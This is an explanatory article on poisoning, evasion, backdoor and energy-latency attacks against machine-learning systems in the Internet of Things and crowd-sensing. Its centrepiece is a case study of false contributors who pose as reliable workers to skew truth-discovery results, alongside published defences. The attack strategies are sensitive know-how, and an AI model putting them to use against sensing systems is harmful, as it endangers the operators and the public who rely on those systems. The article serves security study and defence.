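# Availability attacks and targeted attacks on deep learning in the Internet of Things and crowd-sensing

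## What the attacks are and where they enter a sensing system

The Internet of Things consists of everyday and industrial objects, such as thermostats, pumps, cameras and wristbands, that carry sensors and send data over a network. In crowd-sensing, an organiser collects measurements or reports from many people's own phones and combines them into one result, such as a noise map or a traffic forecast. Both produce more data than anyone could read, so operators use machine learning, and increasingly deep learning, which fits neural networks with many layers to past examples. The fitted network, or model, then sorts new readings into classes such as "fault" and "normal", or predicts a number such as the traffic speed ten minutes ahead.

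An availability attack makes a sensing system useless to its users, either by ruining its overall accuracy or by making it too slow or use too much power. A targeted attack makes the system produce a particular output that the attacker chose, usually on inputs that the attacker also chose, while the system otherwise keeps working. For example, a water company will switch off a fault detector that raises alarms at random, but it will go on trusting one that fails only on the pump that a saboteur has damaged.

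### One reading, from sensor to decision

In a hypothetical but ordinary installation, a vibration sensor sits on a pump in a waterworks. A small computer beside it splits the signal into one-second pieces and sends each piece, as one reading, to a gateway, a device that forwards the whole building's traffic to the company's server. There, a neural network labels the reading "fault" or "normal", and a planner uses the label to decide whether to send a repair crew. The company keeps the readings, labels them using the crews' repair records, and retrains the network on the enlarged set once a month.

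During training, a program adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until a measure of error (the loss) is small on the labelled examples. During inference, the parameters stay fixed and the network labels new readings. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input at inference so that the trained model gives a wrong output, which changes one output at a time. In data poisoning, the attacker submits false data that the system will learn from, which changes the model that produces every later output.

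An outsider can falsify a sensor's readings without a password, for example by knocking on the housing of a vibration sensor or warming a thermometer with a lamp. Encrypting the data later doesn't prevent this, because the readings are already false. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) warn in *Unraveling Attacks in Machine Learning-based IoT Ecosystems* that such tampering can lead to wrong predictions and misplaced maintenance. The computer beside the sensor is often unguarded, and in crowd-sensing it belongs to the contributor, who controls everything it sends. Physical access can also expose the model itself. A chip's power draw, running time and electromagnetic emissions vary with the computation, and Liu and colleagues describe how an attacker with probes can use them to infer the structure and parameters of the model on the chip.

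The gateway handles every reading in the building, so an attacker who breaks into it can reach all the pumps. Operators also run models on gateways, phones, cameras and other edge devices, which process data near where it is collected, because sending it to a distant server takes too long. An intruder who breaks into one of these devices can therefore reach the model itself. The company's own server is harder to break into, and most outsiders can only send it readings and see what it returns. In federated learning, each device computes an update to a shared model from its own data and sends only the update. The raw readings stay on the device, but anyone who controls the device has another way to tamper with the model, by sending a manipulated update. Tampering with updates or parameters instead of data is called model poisoning.

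Anyone whose data the company keeps can influence the training set. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives an example from industrial plants. Plant operators retrain their cyberattack detectors on data from the running plant because its signals drift over time. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining can later mount a real attack that the detector misses. In crowd-sensing, contributors supply the data, and one person can pose as many contributors by opening false accounts, known as Sybil accounts.

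A poisoner often can't choose the label. Someone who shakes the pump controls the reading, but the repair crew decides whether to record it as a fault. Poisoning under this restriction is called clean-label poisoning. The restriction doesn't apply to a crowd-sensing contributor who reports a pothole, because they supply both the measurement and the label.

Many firms download a trained network and adjust it to their own data, or pay another firm to do the training. A dishonest trainer controls every parameter, but the customer will test the model's accuracy before accepting it. In *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of poisoning, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) conclude that an attack on accuracy is not feasible in this setting because the model would fail the customer's test. A model can pass the test if it has a backdoor, which is a planted behaviour that appears only when an input contains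 a particular pattern, called the trigger. A model can also pass after what Cinà and colleagues call sponge poisoning, which makes each prediction slower without making it wrong.

Outsiders rarely tamper with the system's decision, but they may observe it. For example, a saboteur who sees from across the road whether a repair van comes learns one of the model's output labels.

Vassilev and colleagues reduce all these entry points to six attacker capabilities: control of the training data, the labels, the model, the learning algorithm's source code, or the inputs at inference, and permission to query the model. A backdoor planted through the training data is unusually demanding because the attacker has to tamper with that data and later put the trigger into an input.

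### What the attacker knows

An attacker's knowledge of the model is separate from their access to the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's training data, design and settings. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing of these and can at most send inputs and observe outputs. Grey-box attacks fall between the two; for example, the attacker may know the type of network but not its parameters. Few real attackers have white-box knowledge of a waterworks, but researchers still assume it because it shows the worst that could happen and because a defence that works only while it stays secret is weak. Adaptive attackers, who know the defence and design the attack around it, are also classed as white-box.

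The term "black-box" overstates how little an attacker knows. *Wild Patterns* (2017) points out that even an attacker without inside information knows what task the system performs, and therefore roughly what data it was trained on and which changes to an input could matter. Our saboteur knows that the detector works on vibration and was trained on data from pumps. That is enough to collect similar data, train a surrogate model, design an attack against it and try the attack on the real system, where such attacks often work too. The saboteur could also query the real system directly. Recent methods for black-box evasion typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues. A sensor that sends one reading a second can send 1,000 in 17 minutes, so the hard part on a system like this is seeing the outputs.

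### The goals in symbols

Write $x$ for a reading, $y$ for its true label and $f_l(x)$ for the score that the model gives to label $l$. The system outputs the label with the highest score. An attacker replaces $x$ with an altered reading $x'$, which must stay within a distance $d_{\max}$ of the original so that it remains plausible. *Wild Patterns* states untargeted evasion, where any label but the true one will do, as

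$$\max_{x'} \Big[\max_{l \neq y} f_l(x') - f_y(x')\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x,x') \le d_{\max}.$$

In words: find the permitted change that lifts the strongest wrong label as far as possible above the right one. The attack succeeds once the bracket is positive. In targeted evasion the attacker wants a particular label $t$:

$$\max_{x'} \Big[f_t(x') - \max_{l \neq t} f_l(x')\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x,x') \le d_{\max}.$$

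Now the chosen label has to beat all the others.

With two labels, the formulas are the same. If the true label is "fault", the only wrong label is "normal", and both brackets become the score for "normal" minus the score for "fault". With three labels, the formulas differ. Suppose a detector scores a reading 0.50 for "bearing wear", which is correct, 0.40 for "imbalance" and 0.10 for "normal". An untargeted attacker has a gap of 0.10 to close and will push the reading towards "imbalance". The operator would still send a repair crew, though perhaps with the wrong spare part. A saboteur who wants no crew sent has to make "normal" the top label, which means closing a gap of 0.40. Every successful targeted evasion is also a successful untargeted one, but not the reverse, so a targeted attack never needs a smaller change to the reading, and with several labels it often needs a larger one.

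Poisoning has a more awkward form, because the attacker chooses data and somebody else then trains on them. Let $D$ be the honest training data, $P$ the attacker's contribution, $\mathcal{L}$ the quantity that training minimises and $\ell$ the loss on a single reading. Accuracy-degrading poisoning seeks the highest expected loss after training:

$$\max_{P}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\ell(f_{\theta(P)}(x),\,y)\big], \qquad \theta(P) \in \arg\min_{\theta}\, \mathcal{L}(D \cup P,\,\theta).$$

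The right-hand part is the victim's training, which yields parameters $\theta(P)$ that depend on the poison. The left-hand part is the attacker's choice of poison, which takes that training into account. The attacker can't compute the expectation exactly, so they estimate it on a separate set of clean examples. Because the problem is nested, each candidate for $P$ in principle requires a new round of training, which takes a lot of computation. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, reduced the computation by running the training steps backwards to find how each poisoned point affects the final error, which made it feasible to poison neural networks. Five years later, Cinà and colleagues still considered it unclear whether such attacks could seriously damage deep networks in practice, because the ones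 that worked assumed that the attacker controlled a large share of the training data.

With two equally common labels, a detector is least useful when its accuracy is near 50%, not when its loss is highest. A detector that is wrong 95% of the time is as informative as one that is right 95% of the time, once its owner notices the errors and swaps the labels.

Targeted poisoning seeks a chosen output $t$ on a set $T$ of chosen inputs, with general accuracy kept. In the form that Cinà and colleagues give, slightly simplified,

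$$\min_{P}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\ell(f_{\theta(P)}(x),\,y)\big] \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{x \in T}\big[\ell(f_{\theta(P)}(x),\,t)\big],$$

with $\theta(P)$ as before. The second term pulls the chosen inputs towards the attacker's label. The first is the general loss again, the very quantity that the availability attacker drives up. Here the attacker drives it down, because a model that serves everyone else well will stay in use. For a backdoor, $T$ becomes the set of all inputs that carry the trigger. For model poisoning the attacker chooses updates or parameters in place of $P$, and the aims stay the same.

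Many sensing systems output a number rather than a label, so an output counts as wrong when its error is larger than someone can tolerate. The distinction between availability and targeted attacks still applies. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) uses a single formula for both and changes only the data used to measure the attacker's success, which is a representative sample for an availability attack and a particular subset for a targeted one.

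An energy-latency attack ignores the label altogether. If $C(x')$ is the time or energy that the model spends on an input, the attacker seeks the highest cost per input:

$$\max_{x'}\; C(x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x,x') \le d_{\max}.$$

This attack can work only if the time or energy a model uses depends on the input, but the attacker needs only permission to send inputs. The output may be correct but late.

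### The same detector under different attacks

Untargeted evasion differs from both availability attacks and targeted attacks. Most people encounter it first, usually as a photograph that a network mislabels after changes too small for a person to notice, so they can easily mistake it for the general case.

| | Untargeted evasion | Availability attack | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The one input that the attacker alters | Inputs in general, including those of honest users | Chosen inputs, or all inputs with the trigger |
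| Persistence | Ends with that input | After poisoning, until someone repairs the model; with costly inputs, as long as they keep coming and the queue lasts | With evasion, ends with the input; after poisoning, until someone repairs the model |
| Who is harmed | Whoever relies on that one output | All users | Whoever relies on the chosen outputs |
| Success | Any wrong label | A large fall in accuracy, or a large rise in time or energy | The chosen output on the chosen inputs, with the rest unchanged |

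Suppose the pump detector labels 9,500 of 10,000 readings correctly, an accuracy of 95%. An availability attack that lowers its accuracy to 60% leaves 6,000 correct labels and adds 3,500 errors, spread over all the pumps. If faulty and healthy readings are equally common, tossing a coin would score 50%, only 10 points lower, and the company would be right to go back to checking the pumps manually with a stethoscope.

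A targeted attack changes 50 correct "fault" labels to "normal" and changes no others. The detector's correct labels fall from 9,500 to 9,450 out of 10,000, so its accuracy falls from 95% to 94.5%. The attack success rate, which is the share of attacked inputs on which the attacker's goal is met, is 100% (50 out of 50). If all 50 readings come from one pump, that pump can run until it is destroyed while the monthly accuracy report shows a drop of half a percentage point, which takes a great many labelled readings to distinguish from chance. A single untargeted evasion would leave 9,499 correct labels, an accuracy of 94.99%.

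Measuring accuracy does not detect an energy-latency attack. Suppose a detector receives one reading a second and takes 0.4 seconds to process each. If an attacker raises the average processing time to 1.2 seconds while accuracy stays at 95%, the detector needs 12,000 seconds for 10,000 readings, and the label for the last one comes about 33 minutes late.

The example also shows that the distinction between evasion and poisoning is separate from the distinction between the two goals. This detector has only two labels, "fault" and "normal", so targeted and untargeted evasion are the same for it. The availability attack and the targeted attack still differ greatly in how many readings they spoil and whose readings those are.

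Published results can make evasion look like an availability attack. Researchers commonly test evasion by altering every input in a test set and reporting the accuracy that remains. *Wild Patterns* does so for a robot that recognises 28 kinds of household object, and accuracy falls as the permitted change to the images grows. This test assumes that the attacker can alter every image, but an honest user's unaltered image would still get its usual output. To cause a general loss of service through evasion, an attacker would have to be able to rewrite everybody's readings, as an intruder in the gateway could.

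The scope of an attack is better treated as a scale than as two categories. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) grades poisoning attacks by whether they affect a single input, all inputs with a common pattern, all inputs of one class, or the whole model. An attack that hides every fault on every pump from a fault detector affects only one class, and if faults are rare, it barely changes the detector's accuracy. But the detector can no longer do its only job, so the attack fits the definitions of an availability attack and a targeted attack equally well.

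### NIST's taxonomy and the rival uses of the words

The 2025 NIST taxonomy sorts attacks on predictive models mainly by what they violate. An availability breakdown disrupts other people's timely and reliable access to the system. An integrity violation makes the system produce outputs that suit the attacker. A privacy compromise leaks information about the training data or the model. Evasion, targeted or not, comes under integrity, together with targeted poisoning and backdoors. Accuracy-degrading poisoning and energy-latency attacks both come under availability. Model poisoning appears under both headings, which is sensible, since it is a method and can serve either goal. (NIST's web page for Vassilev and colleagues has carried a notice since June 2025 of an error on a page of the index that lists these headings, but the main text places the attacks in the same way.)

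Energy-latency attacks are a newer entry. The corresponding table in *Wild Patterns*, from 2017, has a dash for availability attacks through inputs at inference, because people then thought of availability as accuracy, which only poisoning could destroy for everyone.

NIST's "integrity" category is broader than "targeted attack" because it includes untargeted evasion, and some of NIST's classifications are debatable. For example, NIST classifies poisoning an industrial detector during retraining as an availability attack, but the attacker's goal is for particular attacks to go undetected, which is at least as much a targeted aim.

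The word "targeted" also has two meanings. Muñoz-González and colleagues classify attacks separately by which samples they affect and which error they cause, and use "targeted" only for attacks on particular samples, users or services. Under their scheme, an attack that denies service to a single customer is both an availability attack and a targeted one. They note that others call an evasion attack targeted when the attacker chooses which wrong label the model assigns. A targeted attack, as the term is used here, usually has both features.

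The term "availability attack" is even more ambiguous. Zhao and colleagues use it as another name for untargeted or indiscriminate poisoning, which excludes attacks that increase the time or energy a system uses. Liu and colleagues use it more broadly to include ordinary denial of service, such as sending a smart home so many commands that it can't respond to its owner. That kind of attack requires no machine learning, and measuring how well a network withstands floods of traffic doesn't show how well a model withstands poisoned data.

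In some studies, the "attacker" is someone protecting their own data. Wang, Zhu and Gao (2024), in *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously*, consider a person who publishes photographs and doesn't want strangers to train face recognition on them. Before release, the publisher changes each pixel by at most 8 of its 255 brightness steps. The photographs look the same to people, but a model trained on them performs badly on unaltered ones. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearnable Data*, describe this as similar to availability poisoning in effect but different in intent, which is protection rather than sabotage.

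In *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025), a network trained on clean CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, reaches 95.12% accuracy on the test images, but only 28.12% when trained on a wholly unlearnable version. The size of the drop also depends on how the victim trains. Wang and colleagues tested a method that learns from unlabelled images and found that an early form of such noise, designed against training with labels, lowered its accuracy only from 91.3% to 89.0%. Their own version lowered it by 38.9 percentage points.

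These figures come from a setting where the publisher alters every photograph, so they don't carry over to a crowd-sensing campaign or a waterworks. When only half the CIFAR-10 training images were unlearnable, accuracy recovered to 69.68%, and half is far more than most dishonest contributors could supply.

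## Case: dishonest contributors in a crowd-sensing campaign

A dishonest contributor to a crowd-sensing campaign usually controls a few accounts among dozens or thousands of honest ones. The organiser expects some honest people to be wrong too, so a few odd answers don't raise suspicion. In *Towards Data Poisoning Attacks in Crowd Sensing Systems* (2018), Miao, Li and colleagues worked out how much damage these few accounts can do. They defined and tested an "availability attack" and a "target attack" on the same system, so the two goals can be compared fairly directly.

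The system combines conflicting reports using truth discovery, an algorithm that estimates each contributor's reliability and the true answers together. For example, an organiser might ask 40 drivers whether a road is congested, receive 25 yeses and 15 noes, and have to publish one answer. Truth discovery picks that answer without using a neural network or learning from labelled examples, and no other part of the system uses a deep network.

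The published answers matter to deep learning because people train models on them. If a campaign labels a jammed road "clear", a traffic model trained on that label learns the mistake. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (Ramirez, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes how an attacker can flip labels at random in an availability attack, or flip them so that the model misclassifies one class in a targeted attack. It cites an attack that multiplied classifiers' error by 2.8 to 6 on three datasets, although the attacker knew the training data and the learning algorithm. Miao and colleagues measured the damage to the campaign's answers but did not train a model on them, so the harm to such a model is an inference.

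### How contributors earn their weight

The simplest way to settle conflicting answers is majority voting, which counts a careless contributor as much as a careful one. Truth discovery gives more weight to people who usually agree with the combined result, on the assumption that they are probably reliable. Miao and colleagues attacked a widely used version called CRH, short for "conflict resolution on heterogeneous data". CRH first gives all contributors, known as workers, the same weight. It then alternates between two steps until the results stop changing.

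In the first step, CRH keeps the weights fixed and averages the answers. Write $x_m^k$ for worker $k$'s answer to question $m$, and $w_k$ for that worker's weight. For a question with four choices, $x_m^k$ is a list with a 1 for the choice that the worker picked and a 0 for each of the others. The combined answer is

$$x_m^* = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, x_m^k}{\sum_k w_k},$$

where the sums run over the workers who answered the question. A result of (0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1) means that workers with 70% of the weight picked the second choice, so the organiser publishes the second choice.

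In the second step, CRH keeps the combined answers fixed and recalculates the weights. A worker's loss $L_k$ is the squared distance between their answers and the combined answers, added up over all the questions they answered. The new weight is

$$w_k = \ln \frac{\sum_l L_l}{L_k},$$

the logarithm of everybody's total loss divided by the worker's own loss. In the example above, a worker who picked the second choice adds 0.12 to their loss. One who picked the first choice adds 1.32, which is eleven times as much.

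Suppose the total loss is 40. CRH gives a worker with a loss of 2 a weight of ln 20, about 3.0, and a worker with a loss of 8 a weight of ln 5, about 1.6, so the first worker's answers count almost twice as much. The logarithm keeps the penalty mild, so even a worker who accounts for half the total loss keeps a weight of ln 2, about 0.7, and still influences the result.

A false worker therefore gains by looking reliable. Suppose seven honest workers, each with a loss of 4 and so a weight of ln 10, or about 2.3, report on a road. Four say "clear" and three say "congested", so "clear" leads by 2.3. If the weights stay as they are, a false worker who says "congested" reverses the result with a weight of 3.0 but not with a weight of 1.6. Under majority voting, which truth discovery replaced, one extra vote for "congested" would only produce a tie, so a false worker with a good record can do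 more harm under truth discovery.

### The two objectives

Let $a_m$ be the answer that the organiser would publish without an attack, and $\hat a_m(P)$ the answer once the attacker has added a set $P$ of false answers. The availability attacker wants to change as many of the $M$ answers as possible:

$$\max_P \; \sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat a_m(P) \neq a_m\big].$$

The target attacker picks a set $T$ of questions and an answer $t_m$ for each, and wants as many of them as possible to come out that way:

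$$\max_P \; \sum_{m \in T} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat a_m(P) = t_m\big].$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Both attackers face the same constraint, which is that the organiser runs CRH on the honest and false answers together:

$$\big(\hat x(P), w(P)\big) \in \arg\min_{x,\,w} \sum_k w_k \sum_m d(x_m^k, x_m) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_k e^{-w_k} = 1.$$

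Here $d$ is the squared distance, and $\hat a_m(P)$ is the choice with the largest share in $\hat x_m(P)$. The two steps of CRH solve this minimisation. The condition on the weights stops the algorithm from shrinking the sum by lowering every weight.

Researchers call this nested structure bi-level. Poisoning a trained model has the same structure, with the victim's training in place of CRH. Running CRH on a few dozen workers takes far less computation than training a network.

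These objectives only approximate the attacker's goals. The availability objective counts every changed answer, even if the attack accidentally corrects a mistake by the honest crowd. The target objective has no term for keeping the other answers unchanged, although a target attacker who wants to stay unnoticed would want this.

Under majority voting, the availability attacker's best strategy is to have every false worker give the second most popular answer, because it needs the fewest extra votes to win. The target attacker's best strategy is to have every false worker give the chosen answer. Under truth discovery, both strategies lower the false workers' weight unnecessarily. If 100 honest workers choose one answer and 2 choose another, a few false workers can't reverse the result. Disagreeing only increases their loss, which lowers their weight on the closely contested questions where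 they might have won. A better strategy is to agree with the majority on questions where the false workers can't change the result and disagree only where they can.

If the organiser allows it, the attacker would do slightly better to skip a question whose result they can't change than to agree with the majority on it. CRH, in the form given above, sums a worker's losses rather than averaging them, so even an answer that agrees with the majority adds a little to the total. The attacker can't skip questions if the organiser assigns them and expects answers to all of them.

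To search for the best plan, Miao and colleagues replaced the counts, which jump from 0 to 1, with a smooth function that also reflects partial progress. Their method alternates between running CRH and adjusting the false answers to increase the function's value. The resulting plan is good, but not guaranteed to be the best possible.

### Thirty phone users and nineteen questions

In the experiment, 30 people used an Android app to answer 19 trivia questions, each with four choices, and they could skip questions. The researchers added the false workers' answers after all the honest ones had arrived and before CRH ran, and they averaged the results over 20 runs. In the main availability test, each false worker answered 10 questions picked at random.

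To change 20% of the published answers, or about four of the 19, the optimised attack needed fewer than 12% of all workers to be false, while the naive strategy needed about 21%. With 30 honest people, that is roughly four or five false accounts for the optimised attack and eight for the naive one. With the share of false workers fixed at 10%, the optimised attack changed 20% of the answers when each false worker answered 10 questions, and the naive one did so when each answered 18.

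The workers' final weights explain the difference. With six false workers, the disguised ones ended up with high weights compared with the honest people, whether they answered 5 questions or 15, while the naive ones ended up with very low weights. An organiser who banned the workers with the lowest weights would therefore catch the naive attacker, but would remove some honest people if the attacker used disguised workers.

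Whether a campaign with a fifth of its answers changed is useless depends on the user. Someone reading a noise map out of curiosity may not mind, but the errors would matter a great deal to someone routing ambulances by a congestion map, because nothing in the published results shows which answers are false. The share of changed answers rose more slowly once false workers made up 15% of the total, because the answers with narrow margins had already changed and the rest had solid majorities.

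The target attack was considerably harder. Very few honest workers may support the target answer, so the attacker has a larger margin to overcome. A saboteur who needs a fault detector to output "normal", and not just any wrong label, faces a similar difficulty. The availability attacker can also choose the questions with the narrowest margins, while the target attacker is limited to a fixed list. When Miao and colleagues raised the number of target questions from 10 to 15, the attacker needed more false workers to succeed on the same share of them. Disguise still helped, but it usually reduced the number of false workers needed by only one or two.

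Part of this difficulty comes from the design of the experiment. Miao and colleagues made sure that no target answer was already winning and that not all of them were in second place, so that the two attacks would differ. The false workers answered only target questions, so they could protect their weight only by giving up on some of their targets. The two success rates also have different denominators, because one is a share of all 19 questions and the other is a share of the chosen ones. If drivers are evenly split about whether a street is congested, a shopkeeper who wants that rival's street to show as "congested" may need only one account for a targeted attack.

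False workers can exploit any method that infers reliability from agreement, not just CRH, by disguising themselves as reliable. *Attack under Disguise* (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2018) presents a similar attack on the Dawid-Skene model, an older and widely used method for combining labels. For questions with two possible labels, 0 and 1, this model describes each worker's ability with two estimated probabilities: that they answer 1 when the truth is 1, and that they answer 0 when the truth is 0. The attacker maximizes the number of changed labels plus a constant times the false workers' estimated abilities, so making these workers look more reliable raises the objective even if no more labels change.

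### What the attacker has to see

The attacker in the phone experiment knew every honest answer and the exact algorithm. Miao and colleagues defend this assumption because it measures the worst case, and they add that an attacker might eavesdrop on traffic between the phones and the server, which is difficult if the app encrypts it. The assumption matters a lot because the disguise's advantage comes entirely from knowing which questions are close. An attacker who guesses wrongly disagrees in the wrong places, and the algorithm lowers their weight, as it does for the naive attacker. The 12% figure therefore applies to a very well-informed attacker, and most real attackers would need more accounts.

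In some campaigns, however, the honest data are public. Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, pointed to weather platforms where anyone can see each station's reports. They also extended the attack to numerical answers, such as temperatures, and tested an attacker who sees only part of the honest data.

The attacker picks certain items and tries to move their combined values as far as possible in any direction. This falls between an availability attack and a targeted attack, since the attacker chooses where the errors occur but not what the output should be. Each false value must stay between the lowest and highest honest values for the item so that a simple outlier check doesn't detect it.

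In one test, 38 people had rated the emotion in 700 short texts on a scale from −100 to 100, with ten ratings per text. When 10% of the workers were false, the attack on CRH produced an average squared error of 93.69 on the chosen texts, which corresponds to a typical shift of a little under 10 points on the 200-point scale. Under the rules of the experiment, 10% meant four false workers, only one of whom rated each chosen text. The attack did more damage than false workers who reported random values or always reported the highest honest value. It also worked against the Gaussian truth model, another truth discovery method, which describes each worker's reliability by a variance instead of a weight.

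The attacker with a partial view knows the algorithm but sees only some of the honest values for the chosen items, and so must first estimate what the combined value would be without an attack. Fang and colleagues used bootstrapping, which draws many random samples from the available values, with repetition, and averages the resulting estimates. They drew 500 samples per item, but bootstrapping improved the attack only slightly. With 20% false workers, the damage grew as the attacker saw more of the honest data, and in most cases even a partial view did better than submitting random or maximum values. An attacker who can bribe a few contributors or steal their passwords is therefore dangerous.

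An attacker who sees no honest reports could still use reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a reward for each success. They would submit false answers, look at what the organiser publishes, and do more of whatever worked. In a targeted attack, the reward is clear because the published answer either matches the chosen one or doesn't. An availability attacker gets a much poorer signal. Without the honest reports, they don't know what the answers would have been, so they can't tell which ones they changed. Limited information may therefore narrow the gap in difficulty seen in the phone experiment. However, this learning takes many rounds of similar questions, and a campaign that publishes one noise map a month allows only twelve attempts a year. Neither Miao and colleagues nor Fang and colleagues tested such an attacker.

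### Medians and removals

Fang and colleagues also proposed two defences. The first changes CRH's averaging step. For each item, the organiser sorts the workers by the value they reported, splits them into a few groups, calculates the weighted average within each group and publishes the median of these averages. Suppose ten people with equal weights report temperatures of 18, 19, 19, 20, 20, 21, 21, 22, 30 and 30 degrees, and the two 30s are false. The plain average is 22. In five groups of two, the averages are 18.5, 19.5, 20.5, 21.5 and 30, and their median is 20.5, much closer to the average of the honest reports, which is 20. This method is similar to the robust aggregation that federated learning applies to model updates.

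The defence requires no knowledge of the attack, and it reduced the damage in all three datasets. It becomes less effective as the number of false workers grows, because they end up in more of the groups. With 30% false workers, the remaining error on temperature forecasts for US cities was 14.57, again a squared distance, which corresponds to a typical shift of 3.8 degrees.

In the second defence, the organiser calculates how much the combined values would change without each worker, then removes the workers whose absence would change them most. This left smaller errors than the median method, but the organiser has to know that an attack is under way and how many workers are false, and a real organiser seldom knows either. The method may also remove an expert with a high weight who often differs from the crowd, because such an expert is influential too.

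Fang and colleagues tested both defences with false values that they had optimised against plain CRH or the Gaussian truth model. An adaptive attacker, who knows about the defence, would optimise against the median or the removal rule instead, so the measured improvements are little evidence of how well either defence would work against one. The median also protects better against availability attacks than against targeted ones. It limits how far a few extreme values can move the result, but an attacker who needs a temperature to read 20.5 instead of 20, perhaps to cross a threshold for an ice warning or a payout, doesn't need extreme values.

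### Privacy noise as cover

People who report their location or health may want to hide their true answers even from the organiser. With local differential privacy, the phone adds random noise to each answer before sending it, so the organiser never receives the original. The privacy budget, $\varepsilon$, controls the noise. Any given report can be at most $e^\varepsilon$ times as likely under one true answer as under another. A smaller budget means more noise and stronger privacy.

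For a question with $k$ choices, a phone can achieve this by sending the true answer with probability

$$p = \frac{e^\varepsilon}{k - 1 + e^\varepsilon}$$

and each of the other answers with probability $q = 1/(k-1+e^\varepsilon)$. With two choices and a budget of 3, about 95% of honest reports are true. With a budget of 1, only 73% are. The organiser knows $p$ and $q$, so they can correct the combined result for the noise, although they can't correct any single report.

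Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to LDP-Based Privacy-Preserving Crowdsensing*, found that this noise helps a poisoner in two ways. It makes honest workers look unreliable, so a false worker no longer stands out by disagreeing. Correcting for the noise also magnifies false reports. The organiser makes this correction by dividing by $p - q$, which for two choices is about 0.91 with a privacy budget of 3 and 0.46 with a budget of 1. False workers skip the noise and send whatever suits them, and the correction multiplies the effect of their reports by about 1.1 in the first case and 2.2 in the second.

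Their attack tries to change as many answers as possible in one direction, so its goal is closer to that of an availability attack. The attacker controls 15% of the workers and knows the reports of 30% of the honest ones. One of the two datasets contains 17,729 judgements by 64 people on whether the smile in a photograph is genuine. When the researchers reduced the budget from 3 to 1 on this dataset, the damage rose by 86.4%.

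That figure overstates how much of the damage the attacker caused. Zheng and colleagues measured damage as the proportion of published answers that differ from the correct ones, and heavier noise makes some answers wrong even without an attack. Their comparison with simpler attacks is better evidence because all the attacks faced the same noise. The optimised attack did more damage than any of the others, and by a wider margin when the budget was smaller.

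The other dataset, on the mood of tweets about the weather, is harder to interpret. The researchers numbered the labels from 1 ("neutral") to 5 ("negative"), with 3 for "not related to weather", and averaged the numbers. If half the workers label a tweet neutral and half label it negative, the average is 3, the number for "not related to weather". The smile data avoid this problem because they have only two labels.

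Like the removal method of Fang and colleagues, the countermeasure tries to find the workers who do the most damage. It scores each worker on how likely they are to be false, removes those with the highest scores, runs truth discovery on the rest and checks how much of the attack's effect remains. A search procedure that imitates natural selection then varies the scores and keeps the better sets of scores, for up to 1,000 rounds.

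On the smile data, with a budget of 2.8, the scores reached an AUC of 0.90. The AUC is the probability that a randomly picked false worker gets a higher score than a randomly picked honest one, so guessing would give 0.5. With a budget of 1.0, the AUC fell to 0.73, so the honest worker looked more suspicious in about a quarter of such pairs. The published answers were still more accurate than with the median method. In this case, the noise that strengthens privacy also increases the damage and makes the culprits harder to find.

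To use the countermeasure, an organiser needs to know how many workers are false and what they are trying to do. In Zheng and colleagues' formulation, the search also compares the cleaned answers with the answers before the attack, which a real organiser could only estimate. To save computation, they made all false workers send identical reports, a weakness that the countermeasure doesn't exploit. Honest workers' phones add noise independently, so two honest workers would almost never send the same answers to hundreds of questions, and an organiser could find the false accounts by looking for duplicates. An attacker could vary the reports to avoid this, but the attack would probably do less damage.

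### Finding the culprits, or only the crime

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy*, studied defences that do not require knowing how many attackers there are or what they want. They worked on a simpler task than truth discovery, estimating how many people hold each item on a list (for example, how many use a given emoji most). The attacks they studied are targeted, meant to make a few chosen items look more popular than they are.

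In one common protocol, each phone creates a list of ones and zeros, with one digit per item, and flips many of the digits at random before sending it. A false account puts a one next to every item the attacker wants to promote. To look honest, it then adds ones at random places until the report contains as many as an honest report does on average. With 1,024 items and a privacy budget of 1, that average is about 275, but only about 3% of honest reports contain exactly 275 ones. If every false report does, the surplus of such reports is visible.

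Li and colleagues look for such surpluses, then for groups of accounts within them that support the same items. Their method reached an F1 score of about 0.8 in most tests of the standard attack, compared with about 0.3 for an earlier method. The F1 score combines the share of false accounts found with the share of accusations that are correct, and has a maximum of 1. The new method also ran up to about 120 times faster.

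They then designed an adaptive attack on their own method. In this attack, the false accounts vary their number of ones in the same proportions as honest phones do, which removes the surplus. The method's F1 score against this attack was 0 on all three datasets.

For such cases, Li and colleagues offer a second test, which can detect an attack but not identify who is behind it. Each person holds one item, so the estimated counts should not add up to more than the number of people. Noise can push the total over that limit, so the test adds up only the counts that are too large to plausibly be noise. They ran it 40 times in each setting, half of them without an attack. Against the adaptive attack, the test was right in at least 39 of the 40 runs when at least 5% of accounts were false. With 1%, it did no better than chance on the emoji data, where 1% means about 2,200 accounts. Measures against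 Sybil accounts may be the only obstacle to an attack of that size.

Neither test can detect a contributor who gives the phone a false answer and then lets it add the noise as intended, because the report has the same statistical properties as an honest one. The noise also weakens this attack, since the attacker can't control what the phone finally sends. Li and colleagues therefore treat its effect as the minimum damage an attacker can always do, and compare the other attacks with it. Attacks were also weaker against protocols in which the server makes some of the random choices for the phone, which leaves the attacker fewer choices to manipulate.

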